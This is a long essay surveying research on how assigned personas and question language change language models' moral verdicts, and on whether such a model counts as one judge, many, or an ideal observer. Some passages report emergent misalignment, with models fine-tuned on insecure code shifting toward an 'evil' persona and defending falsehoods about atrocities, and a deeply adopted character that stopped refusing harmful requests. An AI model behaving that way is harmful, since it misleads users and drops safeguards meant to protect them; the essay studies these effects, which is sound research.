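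The effect of personas was milder in everyday disputes. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B on 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit collection, each of which had divided human readers. The models judged the disputes under 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They rated blame from 1 (the poster is clearly at fault) to 5 (the others are).

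Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Personas from the authoritarian right blamed the author most, and those from the libertarian left least. But for every model except Qwen3, every group's average was below the midpoint of 3. Liu and colleagues conclude that personas change the degree of blame rather than its direction. That is true of the averages, but individual verdicts did reverse, as shown by the second half of the study, which consisted of debates between personas that had taken opposite sides of the same dispute.

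Verdicts without a persona were not neutral either. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without one and blamed the author more under every group of personas. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blamed the author less with personas than without. Some of these differences are hard to separate from layout effects. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, GPT-4o's average moved by only 0.13 points, but Llama 4 Maverick's moved by 0.34, from blaming the author to roughly neutral.

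The political effect did not appear when an overlapping team gave the same 131 disputes to other models. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them small, with 1,144 personas described by 26 attributes each. Ideology accounted for 0.2% to 0.5% of the variation in a typical verdict. Chance alone would account for about 0.26% with four ideological groups and that many personas, so most of these models showed little sign that the persona's politics mattered.

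The conflict has several possible explanations. The larger models that Liu and colleagues used may infer more from a political label. A label may also affect answers less when it is one of 26 attributes than when it is one of six. The two teams also report different statistics. With over 65,000 ratings per model, a very small difference between groups can be statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much of the variation ideology explains. Running GPT-4o and one of the smaller models on both sets of personas would help narrow down the explanations.

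Xiao and colleagues did find that personas affected the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. When a persona's description gave its level of a trait, most models exaggerated that trait. In Qwen3 32B, the high-trait and low-trait personas differed by almost 14 standard deviations, whereas psychologists consider a difference of two between groups of people huge. A description that includes "high neuroticism" practically determines the answer to a question about worrying, but a political label doesn't directly indicate who was wrong in a quarrel between flatmates.

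### Which answers stay the same?

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) argue in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* that personas leave a model's main moral values in place. They gave seven models 200 personas assembled from random attributes. One was a divorced 33-year-old Muslim farm manager, born in Macao and living in Italy, with a top income and only early childhood education. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire about general values. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option out of six.

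To compare the foundations, Lee and colleagues use an inertia index. If $H$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they spread over the six options, the index is

$$I=1-\frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

The score is 1 if every persona chooses the same option and 0 if the personas use all six equally. Fairness scored 0.50, care 0.46, and loyalty, authority and purity between 0.17 and 0.20. The fairness score is equivalent to an even split among two and a half options, and the purity score to an even split among four and a half. The order was similar in all seven models, with care and fairness above the other three.

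Some of the evidence for inertia is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues generated three separate sets of 200 personas and found that the models' average answers correlated at about 0.99 across the sets. They concluded that the bias lies in the model rather than in the personas. But three random samples of 200 people from one population would also produce very similar averages, even if the people within each sample disagreed strongly.

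The personas also gave the models little reason to change their answers on care. One item asks about hurting a defenceless animal, which a Muslim farm manager in Italy and a Catholic clerk in Peru would probably both condemn. People generally score high on care and fairness, so without a human comparison it is hard to know whether the models' answers were unusually uniform.

Costa and colleagues' results support the ranking but not a strong version of the inertia claim. In all 15 of their models, the personas differed less on fairness than on the questionnaire as a whole, and in 13 they also differed less on care. Yet the character with the lowest purity score also lowered the care score from 4.11 to 2.91. When Costa and Vicente told ordinary models to play openly toxic characters, the models' care and fairness scores fell. So a persona can change these answers if the character has a reason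 to care less, but ordinary demographic details mostly don't provide such a reason.

A persona's religion can affect some of the values a model expresses much more than others. In a follow-up analysis of three models, Lee and colleagues found that non-religious personas averaged 2.48 on the importance of tradition, compared with 4.32 for Orthodox Christian personas. Religion had a small effect on concern for the welfare of all people, and the persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues leave open how much of religion's effect on tradition reflects stereotyping.

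### Has the model changed its verdict or played a part?

Most of these experiments share a weakness as evidence about a model's moral views, because a model that answers as a conservative mayor when told to is following an instruction. Lee and colleagues opened their prompts with "Let's role-play", and Kim and colleagues told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. If a novelist asks for a cruel character's opinion and gets a kind one, the model has done the job badly. High susceptibility may therefore reflect compliance, and a model with no susceptibility would be bad at role-play rather than firm in its principles.

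Liu and colleagues found incidentally that an assigned role can strongly affect a verdict. When they told GPT-4o to imagine that it was the narrator of the dispute, its average verdict rose from 2.72 to 3.30, towards blaming the others. When they told it to imagine being the narrator's opponent, the average fell to 1.82. The model was probably arguing for whichever side it played, as a debater would, rather than holding two views about who was at fault.

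A persona in the prompt also can't permanently change a model's verdict, because a new conversation without it starts from the same probabilities as before. Any effect it has beyond role-play is limited to one conversation. Fine-tuning, however, can change the default assistant. Costa and Vicente's copies trained on insecure code gave altered answers even when nobody had asked them to play a role.

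One way to look for a change within a conversation is to have the model give a verdict as the conservative mayor, then tell it to drop the role and judge the case again. If it returns to the verdict it gives without a persona, the mayor's verdict was only role-play. If its verdict stays close to the mayor's, either the persona has affected more than the role-play or the model is just staying consistent with what it has already written.

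This comparison needs careful controls, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changes in how they asked for a verdict caused more flips than any change to the story. Asking a model to drop a persona also changes how the verdict is requested. The experiment would therefore need two controls. In one, the model reads an equally long text with no persona and then gets the same closing question. In the other, the model has a persona but steps out of it before giving any verdict, so it has no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

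Researchers could also test whether a persona affects choices outside its role. Suppose a company tells its assistant to talk like a gruff old sailor, then asks it to rank applications to a hardship fund. If the persona changes the ranking, it has altered a decision that the model wasn't asked to make in character. The test isn't conclusive, since the model may assume that it should stay in character for everything. An explicit instruction to use the voice only for tone would help. Testing such choices would also address a concern that Lee and colleagues raise about their own work, that questionnaire answers may not match what a model does in real use.

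We found no study that directly compares a model's verdicts in and out of character. The nearest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who gave each model conflicting instructions, saying first that its judgments should reflect its assigned identity and then that it was an impartial observer of someone else's quarrel. The persona's politics hardly affected the verdicts, but its stated personality strongly affected the model's answers about itself. We would expect this if models play the persona when asked about the character but set it aside when asked about a third party.

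But these models may have been too weak to work out how a political identity would affect someone's judgment of a quarrel, and Liu and colleagues did find political effects in larger models. The persona studies also leave out GPT-5 and its successors and every Claude model after version 4.5, so it is unknown whether current models are better at keeping an assigned role from affecting their moral judgments.

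The distinction between performance and verdict matters less to a user who doesn't know the model is playing a role. If an operator has assigned a persona in the system prompt, someone who asks whether they wronged their sister gets the persona's answer and, unlike the novelist who asked for a cruel character's opinion, has no reason to discount it.

A verdict that changes with the language is harder to excuse as role-play than one that changes with an assigned persona, because the user hasn't asked the model to play anyone. Someone who writes in Hindi usually does so because they speak it, and wants to know whether the act was wrong, not what a typical Hindi speaker would say. If the verdict differs from the one given in English, the model wasn't simply following an instruction. It may have treated the language as an implicit request for a role, but it chose that role itself.

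Li and colleagues' experiment makes this contrast less clear, because their instruction to reason in Chinese also gave the model a Chinese speaker's identity. Their results for the reasoning language are therefore partly evidence about personas, but those for the input language are not.

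## Is such a model one judge or many?

Saying that a language model is only performing when it answers as a conservative mayor assumes that something is playing the mayor, as an actor plays a role. Identifying that actor raises what philosophers call the individuation problem, the question of which processes in a language model, if any, belong to the same mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out the main answers and note that the problem arises even for someone who regards talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction.

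If a model condemned the parents' ultimatum in English and supported it in Chinese, its verdicts are a contradiction if they came from one judge and a disagreement if they came from two.

### The model, the conversation and the thread

The simplest candidate for the judge is the model itself, meaning the function that its architecture and weights define. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers gives three reasons for rejecting this candidate. First, a function is an abstract object that exists whether or not any computer runs it. Second, the function does not change during a conversation, whereas the thing a user talks to seems to take in what the user says. Third, the same weights produce behaviour so varied across conversations that no single character fits all of it.

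Goldstein and Lederman (2025) turn this last point into a test. They hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing these to it predicts its behaviour well enough. A judge would then exist wherever a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires predicts the verdicts, as long as we divide the system no more finely than necessary. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary of the argument, a model as a whole fails this test, but a model running in one conversation tends to pass, because its behaviour mostly follows from a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals the prompt adds.

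Goldstein and Lederman's test gives a less obvious answer when only the language changes. Li and colleagues described each model's verdicts in each condition with seven weights and an intercept, so describing a model as two judges, one English and one Chinese, takes 16 numbers. Describing it as a single judge that is more lenient in Chinese takes nine, because the two languages share the seven weights and differ only in the intercept. If the nine numbers predicted new verdicts almost as well as the 16, the test would favour one judge. The order of the weights was similar in both languages, which suggests that the nine numbers might predict that well.

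In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the things we talk to as virtual "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, bound to the memory of a conversation. A piece of hardware is a poor candidate for the judge, because a service may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. Another candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. But a service may also switch models partway through, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

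Birch (2025) objects that nothing lasts through a conversation the way a person lasts through a day. On a common view, a person persists because memories, beliefs and character carry over time. A model computes each token in a separate run through its weights, called a forward pass, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one pass to another. He concludes that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. A single forward pass could produce the one-letter verdict that Li and colleagues asked for, but writing out the reasons for it would take many passes.

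Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over. Whenever a model processes a token, components called attention heads store two lists of numbers: a value, which contains information, and a key, which indexes it. At a later token, each head compares a query with the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at token 101 can use 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

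Some of the information the links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the first word of the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

This reply is weaker than the numbers make it seem, because the transcript and the weights together determine everything that the attention heads store. Services often discard the stored keys and values and recompute them from the transcript, as Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge. Birch could say that this is the thin connection he described. But the "rabbit" case shows that something like a plan can form before the model writes the words that carry it out, and can influence those words. That is hard to reconcile with a series of unrelated passes.

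The same facts count against the thread. A new model cannot use the old model's keys and values, so it has to build its own from the text. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that it might then finish the rhyme with "habit" instead. The new model could also take a half-written argument about the paternity test to the opposite verdict, and it would be odd to call that one judge reasoning to a conclusion. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

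### From passing characters to stable personas

On the simulator view, which Beckmann and Butlin trace to Janus (2022) and to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), there may be no judge at all. A pretrained model generates characters that fit the text, such as a doctor or a Shakespearean villain. The model itself is too unlike a person to have opinions, and the characters are too numerous, shallow and short-lived to count as minds.

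*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) draws on a method of Wittgenstein's, in which nothing further is left to settle once we have described how people use a word like "mind" in practical life. If we treat "judge" the same way, the number of judges depends on how people find it useful to talk about these systems.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic proposed the persona selection model, which keeps much of the simulator view. On this account, post-training leaves the characters from pretraining in place but makes the helpful assistant much more probable than the rest. If so, the model reliably returns to the assistant by default, which makes the assistant a better candidate for a judge than a villain the model plays for one paragraph.

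There is evidence for something like this inside the model. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers find a persona vector for a trait such as cruelty by prompting the model to show the trait in some replies and suppress it in others, then comparing the activations. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs makes its replies crueller, and subtracting it makes them less cruel.

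These vectors help explain emergent misalignment. When developers train a model on insecure code, the easiest adjustment seems to be a shift along an existing "evil" direction, which also changes what the model says about unrelated topics such as politics or dinner guests. Beckmann and Butlin call such directions gateways because they seem to control which of the responses already latent in the weights the model can produce.

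For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers mapped many characters at once. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, with five different prompts per role. They averaged the activations over the replies for each role, keeping full and half-hearted performances separate, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model. A method called principal component analysis then found the directions along which these vectors differ most. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction *i*, the first *k* directions capture this share of the total:

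$$\text{share}(k)=\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n}$$

Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in activations across personas in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, although the activations have thousands of dimensions. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the sober end. The directions were nearly identical in the version of Gemma without post-training, so they probably come from pretraining.

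Characters could be spread evenly along a small number of directions with no natural boundaries, so a small number of directions doesn't imply a small number of judges. Beckmann and Butlin need the further hypothesis that persona space contains distinct regions that the model tends to enter and is hard to move out of. They see partial evidence for three: the assistant, the evil persona, and "Aura", Chalmers' name for an apparently conscious character that some users report bringing out in long conversations. For example, training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports push a model in much the same "evil" direction.

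The evidence for a distinct assistant region is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model leaves it only under pressure, but *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or questions about the model's own nature, often moved a model out of it. The mapping is also better at distinguishing a ghost from a consultant than at distinguishing two consultants. A slight difference in how lenient two consultants are towards parents could easily lie in the 30% of variation that the main directions leave out.

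If the regions exist, a judge could be a persona rather than a conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin offer two versions of this view. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so a new mind begins when Aura replaces the assistant. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce its behaviour whenever a given persona is active. All conversations with the default assistant would then involve one mind, and a user whose account was deleted could recover the same Aura by coaxing it back in a new conversation.

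A drawback of the instance-persona view is that the new persona begins with another mind's memories, since it has access to everything earlier in the conversation. If this happened to a human, we would say that one person had changed. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod passed through his brain, is usually considered the same man before and after. Beckmann and Butlin answer that this judgment depends largely on his continuing body, and that a model has nothing quite like it.

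They also tested what makes a persona persist. In a conversation that had brought out Aura in Qwen 3 32B, they shifted the keys and values stored for the model's own earlier tokens, and only those, towards the assistant, without changing the text. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. This is one conversation with one model, but it indicates that a persona persists partly because the model attends to its own earlier states.

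The model-persona view has the opposite drawback. Nothing that happens in one conversation affects another, so a single mind can hold contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin compare the conversations to branches that have had different experiences, such as hearing different news. This explains the paternity case less well, because both branches have read the same story, one in English and one in Chinese. If one persona gave both verdicts, it contradicted itself.

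### Is there a moral view underneath the personas?

The model might still be a single judge if it formed its own view of each case and the persona affected only how it expressed that view. Several research groups looked for such a view in 2026 in models' activations rather than their answers, but none tested moral verdicts like those in the earlier sections.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied which tasks a model prefers. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and used the choices to give each task a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates the utility $\hat\mu$ from the activations $\mathbf{x}$:

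$$\hat{\mu}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction in the activations along which liked and disliked tasks separate. For Gemma, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks not used to fit the probe. The direction also affected Gemma's choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for the text of one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs cut it to about 1%.

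The researchers fitted the probe to the default assistant only, then applied it to other personas. The probe scored Gemma's replies 4.52 points higher when they carried out a harmless request than when they replied to a harmful request on the same subject. With an evil persona in the prompt, the harmful replies scored 1.15 points higher. So the probe's direction seems to represent what is good according to the current persona. The evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe fitted to the assistant predicted them with a positive correlation of 0.24.

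Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences common to all the personas, as we might expect if one agent were playing them, and found no clear sign of any. Their evidence is limited, partly because they measured preferences between tasks, such as writing a poem or a phishing email, rather than moral verdicts. The clean reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when they read the probe at the end of the model's own reply. In Qwen, the gap between harmless and harmful tasks narrowed but did not reverse. The probe also did not transfer between the default assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned into a sadist.

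Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied something closer to judgment. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separates true answers from false ones, then checked whether it still did so after various conversations. In one test, they replayed an existing conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, as though Gemma had taken part. By the end, true and false answers about consciousness had switched places along that direction. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 86% to 36%, but only from 99% to 95% on basic science. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the representations shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

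Lampinen and colleagues also found an "ethics" direction, which reversed when the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. This result is the most relevant to moral verdicts but also the least secure. They point out that such a direction may track which answer the situation calls for rather than which is ethical. They corrected for this in their later work on factuality, but the ethics result predates the correction.

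Beckmann and Butlin, who both worked on the study by Gilg and colleagues, cite that study and the work of Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that representations themselves depend on the persona. Lampinen and colleagues more cautiously attribute the changes to the role the model is playing at the time, not to a change in what it knows or believes. They found much smaller shifts after science-fiction stories, where the model was plainly narrating rather than speaking for itself.

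Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that role-play changes much less. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and used truth probes to score false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an ether carries light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised these scores by only 0.05, and prompting also had little effect. Training that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged on a false claim, the misaligned model stood by it 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained on a character's answers.

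Even so, adding a persona to the prompt raised the scores of falsehoods that the character would have believed, relative to the scores of other falsehoods. This held for all 15 characters.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the probe's readings on general science claims held steady, and that the large changes were on claims the conversation was about. Where the probe was read could also matter, because Sturgeon and colleagues read it on statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read it on the model's answer. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

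A moral verdict on a close case is probably more like a disputed claim than a settled fact. If settled facts stay fixed across roles and disputed claims do not, the model would have the same knowledge about the paternity case in every role (what a test can establish, how addiction affects pregnancy) but no shared view of who was wrong. This is only an inference, and the model could still have a shared moral view that no linear probe has picked up.

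A persona-independent view would be hard to recognise even with good tools. The persona selection model predicts that a model told to stop playing the mayor will return to its default verdict even if it has no underlying opinion, because dropping the mayor brings back the most probable persona, the assistant. The return would therefore not show that the model had held that opinion all along. A persona-independent view would have to affect verdicts, or at least appear in the activations, while the model is playing the mayor.

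### Counting the judges in one example

Suppose that someone puts the paternity case to one model in three separate conversations. The first is in English and the second in Chinese, both with no persona assigned, and the third is in English with a prompt that makes the model a conservative mayor. The model condemns the parents in the first conversation and supports them in the other two. The number of judges depends on what a judge is:

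| What the judge is | Judges | What could change the number |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | Using a model with different weights |
| The virtual instance | 3 | A switch of model during a conversation adds one |
| The thread | 3 | Starting another conversation adds one |
| The persona within one conversation | 3 | A change of persona during a conversation adds one |
| The persona across conversations | 1 to 3 | Depends on whether Chinese or the mayor prompt activates a different persona |
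| Nothing (the simulator view) | 0 | There are three characters, however many verdicts they give |

Counting pieces of hardware wouldn't help us decide whether the model is one judge or many, because one server might handle all three conversations, or several might share each one.

Where the table gives three judges, it does so because there are three conversations, not because of the language or the mayor. Asking the English question three times in separate conversations would also give three judges, even if the verdicts were identical. If we asked in English and then in Chinese within one conversation, there would be one virtual instance with two conflicting verdicts. So these views let us call the conflict a disagreement between judges, but only by counting every new chat as a new judge.

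The model-persona view is the only one on which the number of judges depends on how the language or assigned persona affects the model. A conservative mayor described in a one-sentence prompt probably doesn't add a judge, because the mayor is presumably the assistant playing a role. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower and sit on top of them, and the results for historical characters suggest that a prompt usually produces a role. They mention related work in which an assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not.

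Whether the Chinese conversation adds a judge depends on whether a change of language moves a model within persona space, which is still an open question. If the model remains the default assistant in Chinese, one persona has given conflicting verdicts on the same story. If Chinese activates a persona with different standards, the user has unknowingly consulted a second judge.

The method behind *The Assistant Axis* could help settle this. Activations differ between English and Chinese for reasons unrelated to character, such as grammar and vocabulary, and in ordinary chats the persona directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. A researcher would therefore need to compare the shift between languages on moral cases with the shift on neutral requests, such as recipes. They would also need to repeat the 275 roles in Chinese to check that the directions mean the same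 thing there. Measuring only the distance from the default assistant would not be enough, since a Chinese-language persona could be just as much of an assistant and still judge more leniently.

*The Assistant Axis* also reports that limiting how far activations could move along that axis prevented some harmful replies. A similar limit could test whether persona causes the flips. If keeping activations for the Chinese replies within the range of the English ones restored the English verdicts, a shift of persona would be a likely cause. If the verdicts stayed different, the cause would probably be something else.

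In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held Qwen's activations near the assistant end of the axis whenever it was writing, and found that this barely affected its activations while it was reading the user's messages. They infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading. If so, a story in Chinese might change how the model represents the user without changing the persona that answers. The persona would be more likely to shift while the model is reasoning in Chinese. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the reasoning language had the larger net effect, although the native speaker's identity in their prompt may account for part of that effect.

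### What does a judge need?

Most of this debate is about minds, but something could have beliefs and desires without being much use as a judge. To rely on a judge, we need its standards to last from one case to the next, or similar cases will get different verdicts for no reason. We need it to respond to reasons, so that its verdict can change with the relevant facts but not with a mere change of label. We also need to be able to correct it and have the correction hold in the next case.

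The model as a whole does badly on the first requirement, although its weights last as long as anything about it. The weights determine a probability for every continuation of any prompt, and these probabilities reflect the mayor's standards as well as the assistant's. Developers, but not users, can correct a model by retraining it.

A virtual instance responds to reasons better than any other candidate. If the user adds that the woman had already offered to take the test, it can revise its verdict and keep the new one for the rest of the conversation. It also responds to things that are not reasons, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they retold a story from another point of view. Its standards and corrections end with the conversation, so it is more like an arbitrator appointed for a single dispute than a judge with a record. The same is true of a thread, although a thread could last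 longer if the service carried notes from one conversation into the next.

The instance-persona view, which limits the judge to one persona within a conversation, makes the judge's standards steadier but makes correction harder to describe. If a user's arguments gradually move the model into another region of persona space and the verdict changes, then on this view no judge has changed its mind, because a different judge has replaced the one the user was arguing with. Anyone who holds this view would have to distinguish persuasion from replacement, and a boundary in the activations does not show whether the model crossed it because of good reasons or repeated pressure.

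A persona that recurs across conversations comes closest to having lasting standards, if the regions are real and the persona applies the same standards in every language. Developers can also correct it in all conversations at once through post-training. But a user's argument affects only the conversation in which it is made. If a user convinces the default assistant in English that the parents were reasonable, the next person to ask, in English or Chinese, will still get a verdict from the same probabilities as before.

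## Can a judge that varies in this way be an ideal observer?

A judge can be useful if it has reasonably steady standards and is willing to accept correction. The ideal observer of moral philosophy has to meet much stricter conditions because, on this theory, its reactions determine the right answer. In the best-known version, Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with disapproval. No such observer needs to exist, since the theory only concerns how one would react if it did.

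### Firth's conditions

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list six conditions from Firth's account. The observer is:

- omniscient about non-ethical facts, such as who did what and what came of it;
- omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine and use all of those facts at once;
- disinterested, so that it favours no particular person or thing for its own sake;
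- dispassionate, so that emotion does not affect its judgment;
- consistent;
- otherwise normal, like an average human being.

The ideal observer's omniscience covers only non-ethical facts, because it would be circular to define "right" by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right. Firth also couldn't limit the observer's knowledge to morally relevant facts, since selecting them requires a prior view of what matters morally.

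Consistency is the condition that a varying model most obviously threatens. Giubilini and Savulescu give a practical version of it for an artificial adviser. The adviser must give the same output whenever it has the same moral criteria, would select the same facts as relevant, and receives the same type of request. If $V(k,f,\ell)$ is the verdict for criteria *k*, relevant facts *f* and input language $\ell$, then a consistent adviser satisfies

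$$V(k,f,\text{English})=V(k,f,\text{Chinese})$$

Nobody gives Firth's observer criteria to apply, so for that observer consistency presumably means reacting to the same act in the same way whenever and however the question comes up. This is hard for a language model to do, but a program that answers "not wrong" to every question does it in every language. A model would therefore not become an ideal observer just by ceasing to vary.

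### An adviser that borrows the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor to help with ordinary failures. For example, someone who cares about the environment may be holding an empty cup without knowing what it is made of or whether anyone recycles what goes into the nearest bin. The advisor would gather such facts, apply the user's moral criteria to them and identify the option that best meets those criteria. Giubilini and Savulescu wrote before chatbots like ChatGPT, and their examples of existing technology are restaurant-finding apps and IBM's Watson, a system that could help doctors with diagnoses.

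Users who can't state their principles would answer questions about particular situations, and the software would infer a set of rules from their answers. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what that requires could choose a version set up by a Catholic expert, and a utilitarian could choose a different one. In every version, a panel of moral experts would add filters to stop the software from ever recommending killing or stealing, even in the rare cases where that might be right.

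This adviser keeps some of Firth's conditions and loosens others. It is dispassionate, although it can advise a user to show compassion. It is disinterested unless the user tells it to favour someone. It collects only the facts that are relevant under the user's criteria. Giubilini and Savulescu meet the requirement of normality by counting the user and the software as one system.

Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser differs most from an ideal observer in that its advice always depends on an unstated condition. "You ought to eat at this restaurant" is short for "if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to eat at this restaurant". Giubilini and Savulescu do not think ethical relativism is defensible, but they let the user choose the criteria out of respect for the user's autonomy and because they see such an adviser as a practical first step towards something less relativistic.

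Some of the variation between personas is harmless by this standard. If a user asks for a utilitarian's verdict and then for a Catholic's, the criteria change, so the verdict may change too. The standard requires that the same criteria keep producing the same verdict, and Costa and colleagues' measure of moral robustness comes close to testing this. But a persona such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora doesn't specify any moral criteria, so the model has to supply the guide's principles, and the user never sees what they are.

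Agarwal and colleagues unintentionally ran the most direct test of the adviser's consistency. GPT-4 applied the same explicit moral policy much less reliably in Hindi than in English. The criteria and the facts were the same in both languages, so the model failed even the relativised condition, whether or not weak Hindi was the cause.

The proposed adviser also has an advantage over a language model in that it takes in the user's principles separately from the facts, so a user who gets strange advice can check each. A language model computes its verdict from the whole prompt at once, which makes it hard to distinguish the effects of its principles, its factual assumptions and the prompt's wording.

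### The argument from irrelevant features

The case against treating a language model as an ideal observer can be set out in four steps:

1. The language in which someone asks about an act is not a morally relevant feature of the act.
2. An ideal observer's verdict on an act depends only on the act's morally relevant features.
3. The model's verdict on some acts changes when only the language of the question changes.
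4. Therefore, the model is not an ideal observer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Experiments can test the premise that the verdict changes when only the language does, and its obvious weak point is translation. Chinese normally uses different words for an older and a younger brother, so someone translating the story of the woman who told her parents about her brother's hidden daughter may have to choose one, even if the English doesn't specify. Some readers will feel that a younger sister owes an older brother more discretion. If the verdict changes after such a translation, the model may have judged two slightly different cases, both correctly.

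Noise is a much weaker defense of the model as an ideal observer. Many of the flips might also have happened if someone had reworded the story in English, but wording is morally irrelevant too, and so is a label such as "(A)". A critic could replace "language" with "wording" in every step of the argument and reach the same conclusion. The noise floor still matters a great deal for explaining the variation.

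In Firth's theory, an ideal observer's reactions determine which facts are relevant, so it is awkward to define the observer as one who responds only to relevant features. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, including the language of the question, but has no list of the facts that matter. A defender of the model could therefore argue that we can't call language irrelevant in advance. If a fully informed observer reacted differently to questions in Chinese, language would be relevant.

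This defence confuses the act with the question asked about it. Firth's observer reacts to acts, and the parents made their ultimatum whether or not anyone described it to a chatbot. Language can be part of an act. If a doctor explains the risks of an operation in English to a patient who speaks only Chinese, an ideal observer should care about that. But the doctor's use of English is then one of the facts of the case, and a Chinese translation of the case would still state it.

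Very close cases also complicate the premise. If the considerations on each side balance exactly, an ideal observer may have no verdict, and a researcher who demands a one-letter answer will get an arbitrary one. A flip between languages would then not show that the observer had treated language as a moral reason. However, an observer that recognised a tie would recognise it in both languages and say so if the format allowed it. Researchers could offer "too close to call" as a third answer and see how many flips disappear.

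### When the language is a clue

The most promising defence of the model accepts that language has no moral relevance of its own, but treats it as evidence about something that does. Take an invented example in which a parent gives a child's teacher an expensive present. In one country this is an ordinary courtesy, and in another it is close to a bribe. The story doesn't say where it happened. Suppose that a model would call the present wrong with a probability of 0.2 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. If *q* is the probability it gives to the country where the present is a courtesy, then

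$$P(\text{wrong})=0.2q+0.9(1-q)$$

A question in a language spoken mainly in the stricter country might put *q* at 0.1, which makes the probability of "wrong" 0.83. A question in the other country's language might raise *q* to 0.8, which lowers the probability of "wrong" to 0.34. "Wrong" is then no longer the more likely verdict, although the model has applied the same standards in both conversations.

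The location that the model infers matters much less in cases of cruelty. If the model assigns a 99% probability that torturing a cat for fun is wrong in either country, its verdict will be the same wherever it places the story. If the defence is right, researchers should find that flips are common in stories about presents, hospitality and duties to in-laws, and rare in stories about plain cruelty. Most flips should also disappear once both versions of a story name the city where it happened.

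The evidence on this is limited. Qwen3's use of Chinese law for questions in Chinese fits the defence. But *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that changing the language shifted the general values Claude and Gemini expressed even when the prompt named a country.

Even if the prediction came true, the model would not be an ideal observer, because an ideal observer is omniscient and would know where the teacher works without needing clues. The model would be missing a fact, which is a much smaller problem than a shifting standard, because the user can supply the fact or the model can ask for it.

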